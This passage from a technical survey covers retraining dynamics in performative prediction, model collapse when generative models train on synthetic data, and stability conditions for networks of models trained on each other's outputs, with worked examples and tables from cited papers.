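Guarantees for Nash equilibria require stronger assumptions. If c is below 1/2 and the players' effects on the data satisfy a further monotonicity condition, the game is strongly monotone with constant (1 − 2c)μ, and so has exactly one Nash equilibrium. To find it, players must learn how their own parameters change their data. If they can observe only their losses, the bound on the number of steps grows like d²/δ², where d is the number of parameters. If the data respond linearly, players can estimate the response by adding small random changes to their parameters, which reduces this to d/δ.

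For developers who instead cooperate on one shared model, Li, Yau and Wai (2022) prove a necessary and sufficient condition for a unique stable solution in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction with Greedy Deployment and Consensus Seeking Agents*. *Game Dynamics in Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (2025) studies two lenders that compete on interest rates and credit-score thresholds, and argues that the assumption of low sensitivity usually fails in such competitive settings. If borrowers choose the cheaper lender, a tiny cut in one lender's rate can draw all of them to that lender.

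### From convergence to chaos

Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, show what can happen when the data respond too strongly to predictions. Several agents use the same features to predict one outcome, such as a price, and the outcome moves against their predictions. Each agent's influence on the outcome might represent a hedge fund's capital. An agent's parameters are positive weights that add up to 1. In every round, the agent multiplies each weight by exp(−η × slope), where η is its learning rate and the slope is that of its loss with respect to that weight, then rescales the weights so they again add up to 1.

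If the influences are fixed and the learning rates are small enough, the agents converge to the unique stable point from any starting point where all weights are positive. In this model, the stable point also minimizes their total loss. The proof uses a potential function as a Lyapunov function for the ODE limit and needs some technical conditions, including that no feature is redundant. The model has no noise, so the agents can converge exactly with constant learning rates.

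The second theorem concerns what happens as total influence grows while the learning rate stays fixed. With two features, a common learning rate and a condition on how the features correlate, the system is chaotic in the sense of Li and Yorke when total influence exceeds a threshold. There is an uncountable set of starting points from which any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close but never stay close. The system also has cycles of every length. For any fixed learning rate, adding enough agents of equal influence raises the total above the threshold.

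In the paper's numerical example, the stable point gives the first feature a weight of 0.7. If all agents start alike and the learning rate is 0.05, a weight p becomes

p / [p + (1 − p)·exp(u(p − 0.7))]

where u is 1 plus the total influence. The slope of this map at 0.7 is 1 − 0.21u, so the stable point loses its stability when the total influence exceeds about 8.5.

| Round | Influence 4 | Influence 9 | Influence 14 |
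|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Long run | 0.70 | Alternates between 0.57 and 0.83 | Chaotic |

The last column is the paper's chaotic case. In simulations, Piliouras and Yu found that the chaos persisted when agents estimated their slopes from samples, and that the loss also fluctuated chaotically. The weight averaged over time still approaches 0.7. Each round changes the log-odds of p by −u(p − 0.7), and the log-odds stay bounded, so the deviations from 0.7 average to zero over time.

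Li–Yorke chaos can be limited to a set of starting points with zero volume, and the proof considers only agents that start with identical models. The instability comes from overshooting, as with the opposed learners earlier, so smaller steps remove it. Learners that only mix in each other's outputs can't overshoot in this way.

### Adding a penalty until retraining contracts

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, prove that when c is above 1, finding even one approximately stable model by any method, not just retraining, can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. For a small error tolerance δ, this is already true for problems with c no higher than about 1 + 68δ, even with squared loss and data that respond linearly. An efficient algorithm exists when c exceeds 1 by no more than the order of δ⁴.

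A developer can reduce c by penalizing large parameters, which increases μ. Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps*, give an algorithm that does this. Players rarely know D_i, so they can't calculate ε_i or L_i. Instead, each player measures how much the slope of its loss changes when the data change, and divides that by how far the joint parameters moved. If r_i is player i's largest such ratio, full retraining converges when μ is above √(r₁² + … + rₙ²), or above twice that with finite samples. The algorithm updates the ratios in every round and adds a quadratic penalty large enough to meet the condition.

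Despite the paper's title, the proof is still a contraction argument. The players don't need to know how the data respond, but the response must be limited. The theorem also requires a bound over the whole region the path spans, while the algorithm measures only the points it has visited.

The result is an equilibrium of the penalized game, but it may not be an equilibrium of the original game. In the earlier example, the outcome is 0 when the model predicts 1/2 or more and 1 otherwise. Adding a penalty of 1.5θ² makes a prediction of 0.4 stable. The outcome is then always 1, and the developer keeps predicting 0.4 only because of the penalty. Anagnostides and colleagues also warn that extra regularization can remove the equilibria that matter.

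Zhong and colleagues tested the penalty in simulations of how demand would respond to prices, using Uber and Lyft data from 11 locations in Boston. When demand responded most strongly, their algorithm earned the two firms about 215,000 dollars, compared with 158,000 for the best of five other methods and 50,000 for plain retraining. It also settled within ten rounds. They attribute the extra revenue mainly to prices about 5 percent lower, which the convergence theorem doesn't guarantee.

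### Stability for a mixture of models

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid contraction by requiring a mixture of models, rather than a single model, to be stable. The developer draws a model at random from the mixture for each deployment, and each model produces its own data. The mixture is δ-stable if its average loss on all this data is at most δ above that of the best single model on the same data.

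Their theorem concerns no-regret algorithms. An algorithm's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the fixed model that does best in hindsight on the same data. In a no-regret algorithm, regret divided by T goes to zero as T grows, whatever the data are. Suppose a developer runs a deterministic no-regret algorithm with bounded losses, training in each round on a sample from the model just deployed. Then, in expectation over the samples, a mixture that weights all T deployed models equally is δ-stable, where δ is the regret bound divided by T. This holds however the data respond to deployment, even if they change abruptly.

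The proof compares the deployed model's loss in each round with that of a fixed rival model. The developer chooses the deployed model before drawing the sample, so the difference in loss on that sample equals the expected difference plus noise that averages zero. The ODE method required the same property of its noise. Summed over all rounds, the noise has mean zero, and the remaining difference is at most the regret.

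| Algorithm | Losses | Stability error after T rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on all data collected so far | Strongly convex | Order log(T)/T |
| Gradient descent, steps of order 1/√t | Convex | Order 1/√T |
| Gradient descent, steps of order 1/t | Strongly convex | Order log(T)/T |
| Online Newton step | Squared or logistic loss, linear models | Order d·log(T)/T |

Full retraining on only the latest data is not on the list. In the example where the outcome jumps at 1/2, its predictions alternate between 0 and 1 and are wrong every time, with a squared loss of 1. A fixed prediction of 1/2 would have had a loss of 1/4 on the same data. Retraining on all past data instead gives predictions of 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43 and so on, approaching 1/2. The outcomes are then half zeros and half ones, and no fixed model does better on them in the limit. But 1/2 is not itself a stable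 model, because the outcome would always be 0 if the developer deployed exactly 1/2 every time.

Farina and Perdomo prove that if each of several players runs a no-regret algorithm on its own losses, the mixture of all the joint rounds is stable. The error is the largest of the players' regret bounds divided by T. The result requires no condition on the combined sensitivities, so it holds for any number of players. They prove a similar result for data that depend on every model deployed so far, as text collected from the web does, but it guarantees only that no fixed model would have done much better on the data that the sequence of models produced.

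This more general result is also weaker, because it doesn't guarantee that the parameters converge or that any single model is stable. To keep the guarantee in future deployments, a developer has to store the old models, including the poor early ones, and draw from them at random. With several players, the mixture is over whole rounds, so everyone has to draw the same past round. If each player draws independently, the combinations may produce data that never occurred during training, and the theorem doesn't cover them. By contrast, when c is below 1, earlier work by Drusvyatskiy and Xiao shows that a single model, the average of the deployed ones, is approximately stable.

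Stability is also weaker than optimality. The theorem compares the mixture with rivals on the data that the mixture produced, not on the data those rivals would have produced. Farina and Perdomo cite worst-case examples in which a stable solution has the highest possible loss on its own data, as with the firm whose retraining led to zero profit. They leave open which kinds of data response would make stable solutions optimal.

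## Sampling noise and collapse in generative models that share data

Most of the guarantees so far describe what retraining does on average. A generative model trained on a finite sample of generated data can also lose whatever the sample misses, because the next sample comes from the poorer model. Model collapse is the loss of quality or diversity when developers repeatedly train models on generated data. It can happen even when the average update is zero, so we begin with the case of one model and no real data.

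### One model refitted to its own samples

A simple example is a Gaussian, or bell curve, which has two parameters, a mean and a variance. In each round, n numbers are drawn from the current Gaussian, and it is refitted by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make those numbers most probable. The new mean is the sample average, and the new variance is the average squared distance from it.

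The points in a sample of size n lie closer, on average, to the sample mean than to the true mean, so the fitted variance is on average only 1 − 1/n times the true variance. After t rounds, the expected variance is (1 − 1/n)^t times the original. With n = 100, about 37 percent remains after 100 rounds.

As the fitted variance shrinks, the mean moves at random. If the current variance is v, the sample average differs from the current mean by a random amount with variance v/n, and the fitted variance falls by the same v/n on average. After 100 rounds at n = 100, the mean has typically moved by 0.8 of the original standard deviation. In the end the model produces the same number every time, and that number is as unpredictable in advance as one draw from the original distribution.

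Statisticians usually correct the bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. The average variance then stays the same from round to round, but the model still collapses, because each round multiplies the variance by a random factor whose average is 1, and a long product of such factors usually shrinks. For example, a rise of 10 percent followed by a fall of 10 percent leaves 99 percent of the original variance.

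| Rounds, n = 100 | Average variance left, dividing by n | Median run, dividing by n | Average variance left, dividing by n − 1 | Median run, dividing by n − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 100% | 90% |
| 100 | 37% | 13% | 100% | 36% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.004% | 100% | 0.6% |

Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, prove that for Gaussians in any number of dimensions, the average standard deviation shrinks exponentially over rounds of retraining, even with the n − 1 correction. Larger samples slow the shrinkage but don't stop it.

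The average variance stays at 100 percent of its starting value because the variance grows very large in a few runs. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, simulated 10,000 runs with n = 100, a known mean and a starting variance of 1. The share of runs with a variance below 0.05 rose from about 10 percent after 100 rounds to over 70 percent after 500, yet the largest variance by then was above 10,000. The average squared error therefore goes to infinity while almost every run loses its diversity. Xu and colleagues argue that collapse should be defined by its probability rather than by average error, since a developer trains only one sequence of models.

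The ODE limit does not capture this collapse. With unlimited samples, G returns every Gaussian unchanged, so the drift G(x) − x is zero everywhere and the ODE is dx/dt = 0. The spectral radius is 1 at each of these fixed points, so the local test is inconclusive. The loss of variance comes entirely from sampling noise, which weakens as the variance falls, so a model that has nearly collapsed is unlikely to recover.

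### Keeping the original real data

Now suppose that the developer mixes the original real data with new outputs in every round. With unlimited samples, the model that fits the real data best is a fixed point for any s. Bertrand and colleagues prove that retraining converges to it from nearby starting points if

(1 + q)·s/(1 − s) < 1/2

Here s/(1 − s) is the number of synthetic examples per real one, and q = Ld/μ measures how imperfect the best model is. In this formula, d is the Wasserstein distance between the real data and the best model's outputs, L is an upper bound on how fast the curvature of the log-likelihood changes from one data point to another, and μ is the least curvature at the best model. The proof also requires q to be below 1. If the best model is perfect, q = 0 and s must be below 1/3, while for q = 0.5, s must be below 1/4.

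This condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the model can match the real data exactly, a direct calculation shows that each round multiplies small errors by s, as it did for the mean-estimating learners, so retraining converges locally for every s below 1. With finite samples, the theorem guarantees only that the parameters stay near the best model. Their distance from it shrinks as the sample size grows, except for any error left by the training method.

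Bertrand and colleagues also retrained image generators on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and on a set of faces. Every model trained only on its own outputs deteriorated. A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, stayed stable on CIFAR-10 at every share they tried up to s = 1/2, but on the faces it was stable only below about s = 1/3. Its precision, a measure of realism, fell over the rounds, while its recall, a measure of diversity, rose. So although retraining on mixed data reduces diversity in the Gaussian example, it doesn't always do so.

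A model may also converge to a distribution other than the real one. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) studies diffusion models that receive fresh real data in every round. It finds that the error caused by cutting the diffusion process short is enough on its own to make the model drift progressively away from the real data.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

In the Gaussian example, each round's data replace the last round's. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compares this with adding each round's data to all the earlier data. In linear regression, when data accumulate this way, the test error stays below a finite bound no matter how many rounds follow, even though only the first batch is real.

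A learner that estimates a mean from batches of n numbers with variance 1 shows why. If each batch replaces the last, every round adds a new error of variance 1/n, so the total variance after t rounds is t/n. If the batches accumulate, the learner moves its estimate only 1/t of the way toward the new batch's mean in round t, as in the ODE method. The drift is zero because each new batch is centered on the previous estimate, so only noise adds up.

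With these steps, the total variance never exceeds π²/(6n), or about 1.64/n, so endless retraining adds at most 64 percent to the first model's squared error. According to Xu and colleagues, Dey and Donoho extended the regression result to exponential families, a broad class of statistical models that includes Gaussians.

The real share of the pool falls towards zero here, so a synthetic share close to 1 doesn't by itself cause collapse. The old batches prevent collapse by making each new one count for less. But training on an ever-larger pool takes more and more compute, and Vu and colleagues think developers more often train on a fixed-size sample from it. In the mean example, if each sample contains n numbers, the error still has a limit, but that limit is higher, at about 2.9/n.

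None of these schemes can beat the original model on average. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) points out that all the synthetic data come from the same n real samples and so cannot contain more information than those samples.

A developer who discards old data can instead generate more new data in each round. If synthetic round t uses c(t) times the original n samples, the error of the estimated mean approaches

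(1/n)·(1 + 1/c(1) + 1/c(2) + …)

If the sample size doubles every round, the error settles at 2/n. Xu and colleagues show that, for unbiased estimates, the error stays bounded even if the sample size grows only slightly faster than the round number t. With growth of c(t) = t^1.1, the error settles at about 11.6/n.

A biased estimator needs much more data. Suppose the estimate is always too high by one over the square root of the sample size. These biases add up directly, whereas random errors partly cancel and only their squares add up. The sample size must therefore grow faster than t². By round 100, growth of t^1.1 requires 158 times as many samples as in the first synthetic round, and t^2.1 requires nearly 16,000 times as many.

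### Fresh real data and how to weight it

Developers can also collect new real data between rounds. He et al. study a developer who receives n real samples and generates m synthetic ones in each round, then discards both after training. Privacy law may require developers to discard data, since people can ask companies to delete their data.

For a mean with data of variance 1, let w be the weight on the average of the new real data, leaving 1 − w for the synthetic average. In the long run, the squared error V must reproduce itself:

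V = w²/n + (1 − w)²·(V + 1/m)

Solving for V and minimizing over w gives a best weight of (√(k² + 4k) − k)/2, where k = n/m. The error at that weight is w/n, compared with 1/n for the latest real data alone. When the two samples are equally large, the best weight is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio.

| Synthetic samples per real one | Best weight on real data | Error at the best weight, times n | Error from simple pooling, times n |
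|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.270 | 0.270 | 0.524 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.502 |

Simple pooling, which counts every sample equally, is never optimal. Its error is always at least half the error from using real data alone, while the best weighting keeps improving as the developer generates more data. He and colleagues find that, for large samples, the same weight is best in generalized linear models (which include logistic regression) and in estimates that assume no particular distribution.

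Synthetic data help in this setting because the previous model's outputs contain information about real data that the developer no longer has. If the developer kept all the real data, the error would fall to 1/(nt) after t rounds and the synthetic data would be unnecessary. The weighting also requires the developer to distinguish real data from synthetic data, for example with watermarks, which Vu and colleagues consider unreliable.

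Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, drop the weighting and do not assume a particular kind of distribution. In each round, the developer adds new real and synthetic data to everything collected so far, without knowing which is which, and retrains on the whole pool. Suppose that on real data alone the method's error after t rounds would fall like 1/t^p. Wang and colleagues prove that when a share s of each new batch is synthetic, the error falls at least as fast as the slower of 1/t^p and 1/t^(1−s), with an extra logarithmic factor when p = 1 − s.

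The ODE explains the exponent 1 − s. Let D be the pool's distance from the real distribution. If the model reproduces the pool closely, a new batch is about s·D from the real distribution, because a fraction s of the batch is synthetic and the rest is real. Round t moves the pool about 1/t of the way towards the new batch, so the drift is −(1 − s)D and the step size is 1/t. ODE time then grows like ln t, and D falls like e^(−(1−s)·ln t) = 1/t^(1−s).

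With p = 1/2, a common rate in statistics, synthetic shares below one half don't change the exponent. At s = 0.9, halving the error takes 1,024 times as many rounds, versus 4 times as many on real data alone. The measured rates roughly followed this pattern in simulations with a mixture of two Gaussians. Wang and colleagues also trained a diffusion model on handwritten digits with s as high as 0.75. They judged from sample images that it converged, but didn't measure its distance from the real data.

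The theorem covers Wasserstein distance and several similar measures, but not likelihood or cross-entropy, the loss usually used to train language models. It also assumes that the real data are representative. If they have a fixed bias, the model converges to the biased distribution at the same rate.

### Several learners that share a pool of outputs

*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) investigates whether language models that differ in their training data can correct each other's errors when they retrain on their collective outputs. Vu and colleagues derive exact formulas for a simpler system of K linear regression learners, each of which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features.

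Each learner has private real data, and all have the same public real data. In every round, all the learners generate answers, which go into a common pool, and each learner takes a share s of its data from that pool. So every learner trains on its own outputs as well as the others'. Let x(t) be the list of all learners' weights after t rounds, and let r be the list of estimates that each real dataset would give on its own. Then

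x(t+1) = P·r + Q·(x(t) + noise)

The matrix P determines how much each learner takes from each real dataset, and Q how much it takes from each learner's outputs. Q is therefore the Jacobian of G. The noise comes from estimating weights from finitely many generated answers, and N is its covariance. Given the real data, x(t) is normally distributed with mean M(t)·r and covariance C(t), where

M(t+1) = P + Q·M(t)

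C(t+1) = Q·(C(t) + N)·Qᵀ

and Qᵀ is Q with its rows and columns exchanged. The second formula passes the old uncertainty and the new noise through Q together. If the spectral radius of Q is below 1, old influences fade and both quantities approach limits:

M = (I − Q)⁻¹·P

C = QNQᵀ + Q²N(Q²)ᵀ + …

where I is the identity matrix.

Suppose the two mean-estimating learners from the earlier example, whose real data have means 0 and 1, now both train on the pool. Each new estimate includes s times the average of the two current estimates, so all four entries of Q are s/2 and its eigenvalues are s and 0. An error common to both learners shrinks by a factor of s per round, while any difference between their errors disappears after one round. At s = 0.5, the estimates settle at 0.25 and 0.75, compared with 1/3 and 2/3 when each learner trained only on the other's outputs.

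At s = 1, the first eigenvalue is 1 and the guarantee fails. All K learners become identical after one round, then move together at random. If each generates n samples of variance 1 per round, the variance of their common estimate grows by 1/(Kn) every round, as it would for one learner generating Kn samples. Adding learners slows this drift but doesn't stop it. The theory fixes the amount of noise in generated answers, so the learners' outputs keep their spread. It therefore describes growing error but not the loss of diversity seen in the Gaussian example.

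If no learner has real data on a topic, the learners know about it only from each other, so the topic behaves as if s = 1 even when the overall synthetic share is low. Vu and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the generated data cover the same features as a suitable mixture of the private and public data. Under this assumption, the spectral radius is below 1 for every s below 1, provided the private data have enough weight in that mixture.

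Both learners can converge to the truth on a topic even if only one of them ever receives real data about it. Suppose that s = 0.5 and only B has real data. A's new estimate is (a + b)/2, and B's is half the true value plus (a + b)/4. The spectral radius of this update is 0.75, which is below 1, so both estimates converge to the true value.

### Transfer and homogenization in language models

Vu and colleagues tested these ideas on three small language models: OPT-350m and the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. They used the setup from the first section, with a science copy and a mathematics copy of each model, and gave both copies text from books as public data. The table gives the results with private and public data weighted equally, after 15 rounds for the two smaller models and 8 for the largest.

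| Model, and what the loss measures | Loss at the start | Final loss, s = 0 | Final loss, s = 0.5 | Final loss, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350m: science copy on science | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| OPT-350m: mathematics copy on mathematics | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| OPT-350m: science copy on mathematics | 3.1 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| OPT-350m: mathematics copy on science | 5.1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
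| Llama 1B: science copy on science | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Llama 1B: mathematics copy on mathematics | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Llama 1B: science copy on mathematics | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Llama 1B: mathematics copy on science | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3B: science copy on science | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3B: mathematics copy on mathematics | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3B: science copy on mathematics | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
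| Llama 3B: mathematics copy on science | 3.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

The column for s = 0 shows that the gains come from the other copy's outputs. Without them, the loss on the other copy's subject never fell and usually rose. At s = 0.5, that loss fell in every case, while the loss on a copy's own subject hardly changed. At s = 1, the copies still learned from each other, but their losses on their own subjects rose, especially in mathematics. With a third copy trained on reasoning questions, every copy improved on the other two copies' subjects at s = 0.5.

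Vu and colleagues conclude that s = 0.5 with equal weights for private and public data works best, but the evidence for the equal weights is weak. When they left the public text out of the Llama 1B runs at s = 0.5, all four losses ended 0.1 lower, although they treat differences that small as no change. When they left out the private data, synthetic data partly made up for it. The science copy's loss on science rose from 2.8 to 4.5 at s = 0 but only to 3.1 at s = 1. He and colleagues report a similar result, in which a model's outputs substitute for real data that the developer no longer uses.

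To measure homogenization, Vu and colleagues converted the two copies' answers into vectors and calculated how similar the vectors' directions were, with 1 meaning identical.

| Llama 1B, prompts from | Similarity at the start | After 15 rounds, s = 0 | After 15 rounds, s = 0.5 | After 15 rounds, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Mathematics questions | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
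| Public books | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

On the private subjects, the copies grew apart at s = 0 and grew more alike once they shared outputs. On the public books, they grew more alike even at s = 0, because both trained on the same text. Similarity alone is a poor sign of damage. It was about equally high at s = 0.5 and s = 1, but the mathematics copy's loss on its own subject rose from 1.3 to 1.9. Wei and colleagues also found that more synthetic data generally makes models more alike in networks of image models with different real data.

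These runs are probably weak evidence about the long-run limit. Each round had 12,500 training examples available, but the published settings for the 15-round runs amount to only about 400 training sequences per round, which is closer to a partial update than to full retraining. The prompts for the generated answers also came from the real private datasets, so some real text entered every round even at s = 1.

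### A text model and an image model that train each other

*Convergence Dynamics and Stabilization Strategies of Co-Evolving Generative Models* (Gao and Li, 2025) studies a text model and an image model that train on each other's outputs, at first with no real data. The motivating example is a video platform where a text model suggests hashtags, an image model produces pictures for them, and each later trains on the results. The paper represents the text model as a list of K captions with probabilities p₁ to p_K. The image model has a separate Gaussian for each caption and draws its "images" from that Gaussian.

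To update the text model, the procedure draws N captions and generates one image for each. For each image, it calculates the probability that each caption produced it, given the current models. It then averages these probabilities over all N images to get the text model's new list of caption probabilities. To update the image model, the procedure generates new images and refits the mean and covariance for each caption.

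If the image model stays fixed, each caption's expected probability after a round equals its current probability, so the process is a martingale. A martingale that stays between 0 and 1 converges with probability 1, but not necessarily to a diverse mixture. While several captions remain and their images differ, every round adds noise, so the probabilities settle only when one caption has all the probability. Since the expected probabilities never change, a caption that starts at 5 percent has a 5 percent chance of being the one that remains.

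Gao and Li measure the text model's diversity by H = 1 − (p₁² + … + p_K²), the probability that two random captions differ. They prove that its expected value after t rounds, with one text update in each, is at least

(1 − 1/N)^t · H₀

where H₀ is the starting diversity. The text model loses diversity at exactly this rate when every image reveals its caption with certainty, because the new probabilities are then just the frequencies in a sample of N. This is the same rate as for the Gaussian's variance at the start of this section. With N = 1,000, at least 37 percent of the diversity remains on average after 1,000 rounds. If the images for different captions overlap heavily, they say little about which caption produced them, and the loss can be arbitrarily slow.

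The image model collapses too if the text model stays fixed. For images with d dimensions, Gao and Li find that the spread for a caption with probability p shrinks in each round by a factor of about

1 − (d + 1)/(8(N + 1)p)

Rare captions lose their variety faster because they receive fewer images. With d = 2 and N = 1,000, the spread halves in about 111 rounds for a caption with probability 0.06 and in about 629 rounds for one with probability 0.34.

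When both models train, each speeds up the other's collapse. As the images for each caption become more uniform, the caption becomes easier to infer from an image, so the text model loses diversity faster. As the text model concentrates on a few captions, the others receive fewer images, and the spread of those images shrinks faster. In simulations with five captions, the text model collapsed sooner when the image model updated more often between text updates. But the limit of (1 − 1/N)^t still holds, so an image model can speed up the text model's collapse only to the rate at which a list of probabilities would collapse if repeatedly resampled from itself.

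Outside data can stop the collapse. In one version, a new caption arrives in each round with some probability and takes a fixed fraction of the total probability from the existing captions. With N = 1,000, if a caption arrives in 5 percent of rounds and takes 10 percent, Gao and Li's theorem guarantees a long-run average diversity of at least about 0.18. Their bound includes only the diversity that a new caption adds. Including the diversity already present as well raises the guarantee to about 0.86. New captions take only 0.5 percent of the probability per round on average, but this is enough to maintain diversity because sampling removes at most 0.1 percent of it per round.

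Adding a single outside image per round also kept the image model from collapsing in simulations of 10,000 rounds with 1,000 generated images each, although the theorem requires at least two. Adding more outside images keeps the average image closer to the original one.

In these theorems, preventing collapse means only that diversity stays above zero, which is a low standard. Wang and colleagues report that in an early experiment, Shumailov and colleagues reused 10 percent of the original real data in every round, which slowed the degradation but didn't stop it. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), which analyzes mixtures of human and synthetic data geometrically, concludes that avoiding collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied.

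## Stability and diversity in networks of many models

In Vu and colleagues' setup, all learners draw on one common pool of outputs, but real developers choose their own sources. Wei and colleagues allow any pattern of which models train on which others' outputs. They give a test for whether such a network settles and a formula for how different the models remain if it does.

### The graph and the amplification factors

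The models are the nodes of a directed graph. An arrow from model j to model i means that i trains on j's outputs, and the arrow's weight w_ij is the fraction of i's synthetic data that comes from j. A model may also train on its own outputs. The weights of the arrows into each model add to 1. A separate number, the synthetic share s_i, measures how much of model i's training data is synthetic.

Suppose the network is at a fixed point and model j's parameters then change by a small distance r. The resulting change in j's outputs changes the slope of model i's average loss by at most s_i·w_ij·M_i·r, where M_i measures how sensitive that slope is to the parameters of i's source models. Model i's parameters then move until the slope is zero again, and they move less if the loss curves more sharply.

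On real data the curvature is at least μ_i. Synthetic data can reduce it by at most s_i·L_i·d_i. Here d_i is the largest Wasserstein distance between i's real data and the outputs of any of its sources, and L_i limits how fast the curvature changes with the data. Model i therefore moves by at most c_i·w_ij·r, where

c_i = s_i·M_i / (μ_i − s_i·L_i·d_i)

This is the model's local amplification factor. The reasoning is the same as for the contraction factor εL/μ in performative prediction, except that it holds only near the fixed point and requires μ_i > L_i·d_i.

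The comparison matrix has c_i·w_ij in row i and column j. Wei and colleagues prove that if its spectral radius is below 1, full retraining converges to the fixed point from every starting point close enough to it. In the long run, each round multiplies the error by at most the spectral radius.

The proof compares this matrix with the Jacobian of G, which has one block for each pair of models. No block is larger than the corresponding entry of the comparison matrix. After t rounds, an error has traveled along every chain of t arrows, and the t-th power of the comparison matrix sums the worst-case effects over these chains. The real errors therefore can't grow faster than the powers of the comparison matrix. Vu and colleagues could write down the Jacobian exactly for linear regression, but for nonlinear models usually only a bound is available.

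For the two mean-estimating learners, the bound is exact. If their outputs are normally distributed with variance 1, the curvature is 1 everywhere, so μ = 1, L = 0 and M = 1. The amplification factor is then s. Each learner takes all its synthetic data from the other, so the comparison matrix equals the Jacobian calculated earlier, which has spectral radius s.

### When the graph matters

Because each model's weights add up to 1, row i of the comparison matrix adds up to c_i, the amplification factor of model i. The spectral radius of a matrix without negative entries lies between its smallest and largest row sums. So if all the models have the same amplification factor c, the spectral radius is c on every graph, whether the models form a ring, train on all models' outputs, or train only on their own.

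More generally, a network passes the test on every graph if all its factors are below 1, and fails on every graph if none is. The graph affects the verdict only when some factors are below 1 and others are not. Take two models with factors 1.5 and 0.5:

| Source of each model's synthetic data | Spectral radius |
|---|---|
| Only its own outputs | 1.5 |
| Half its own, half the other's | 1.0 |
| Only the other's outputs | 0.87 |

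The pair passes only in the last case, where every error must go through the steadier model before it returns. In a larger network, the spectral radius can depend on one model's factor alone. If all the models, including model A, train only on A's outputs, the spectral radius equals A's factor, because errors in the other models never reach A.

Wei and colleagues also give a simpler condition, which requires the largest amplification factor times the spectral norm of the weight matrix to be below 1. The spectral norm is the most that a matrix can stretch any vector. They conclude that a graph with a larger norm tolerates less synthetic data, but this follows only from the simpler condition. The norm is never below 1, and the row-sum argument shows that keeping the largest factor below 1 is already enough. If ten models all train on A, the norm is √10, so the simpler condition requires every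 factor to be below 0.32, even though factors below 1 are enough.

### Cycles

An error can keep growing only if it returns to a model it has already affected, which requires a cycle in the graph. The gain of a cycle with ℓ arrows is the ℓ-th root of the product of the entries c_i·w_ij along it. Wei and colleagues prove that the spectral radius of the comparison matrix is at least as large as every cycle gain, so a network that passes the test has no cycle with a gain of 1 or more. A cycle's length alone does not affect its gain, because the root averages the amplification over the steps.

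The cycle with the largest gain can be a bottleneck for the whole system. A single cycle with a gain above 1 is enough to make a network fail the test, but a network can also fail when every cycle has a gain below 1. Suppose three models each have an amplification factor of 1.5 and take a third of their synthetic data from each of the three, themselves included. Every entry of the comparison matrix is 0.5, so every cycle has a gain of 0.5. But each row adds up to 1.5, so the spectral radius is 1.5. If all three models start with an error of 1 and respond as strongly as the bound allows, each receives an error of 0.5 from each of the three sources. The errors grow to 1.5 after one round and 2.25 after two.

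The spectral radius in this example is as large as the cycle gains allow. *Asymptotic formulae and inequalities for point spectrum in max algebra* (Manjegani, Peperko and Shokooh Saljooghi, 2021) cites a known inequality that, for n models, the spectral radius is at most n times the largest cycle gain. Here that limit is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, which the example reaches exactly. The inequality also guarantees that a network of n models passes, with a spectral radius below 1, whenever all its cycle gains are below 1/n.

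The cycle condition would be sufficient if each model responded only to the largest of its incoming errors. Dashkovskiy and colleagues prove a small-gain theorem of this kind for control systems whose inputs are combined by taking the maximum. But the errors in a training set add up, so we need a condition on the spectral radius instead.

### How cautious the test is

In an appendix, Wei and colleagues study four linear learners for which they can calculate everything exactly. One learner's outputs influence the others 1.8 times as strongly as usual. The published figures match rings in which each learner takes either 50 percent (weak) or 90 percent (strong) of its synthetic data from one neighbor and the rest from itself. The first three numeric columns are for s = 0.5.

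| Graph | True spectral radius | Comparison matrix | Largest cycle gain | Test passes for s below | Retraining converges for s below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.556 | 0.556 |
| Weak ring | 0.606 | 0.700 | 0.450 | 0.714 | 0.825 |
| Strong ring | 0.582 | 0.674 | 0.604 | 0.742 | 0.860 |
| Fully connected | 0.600 | 0.900 | 0.225 | 0.556 | 0.833 |

Coupling makes this system more stable because it dilutes the influence of the one learner that reacts too strongly to its own outputs. On the fully connected graph, the test does not reflect this benefit and gives the same values as for isolated models, because the comparison matrix applies M_i, the sensitivity to the strongest source, to every source.

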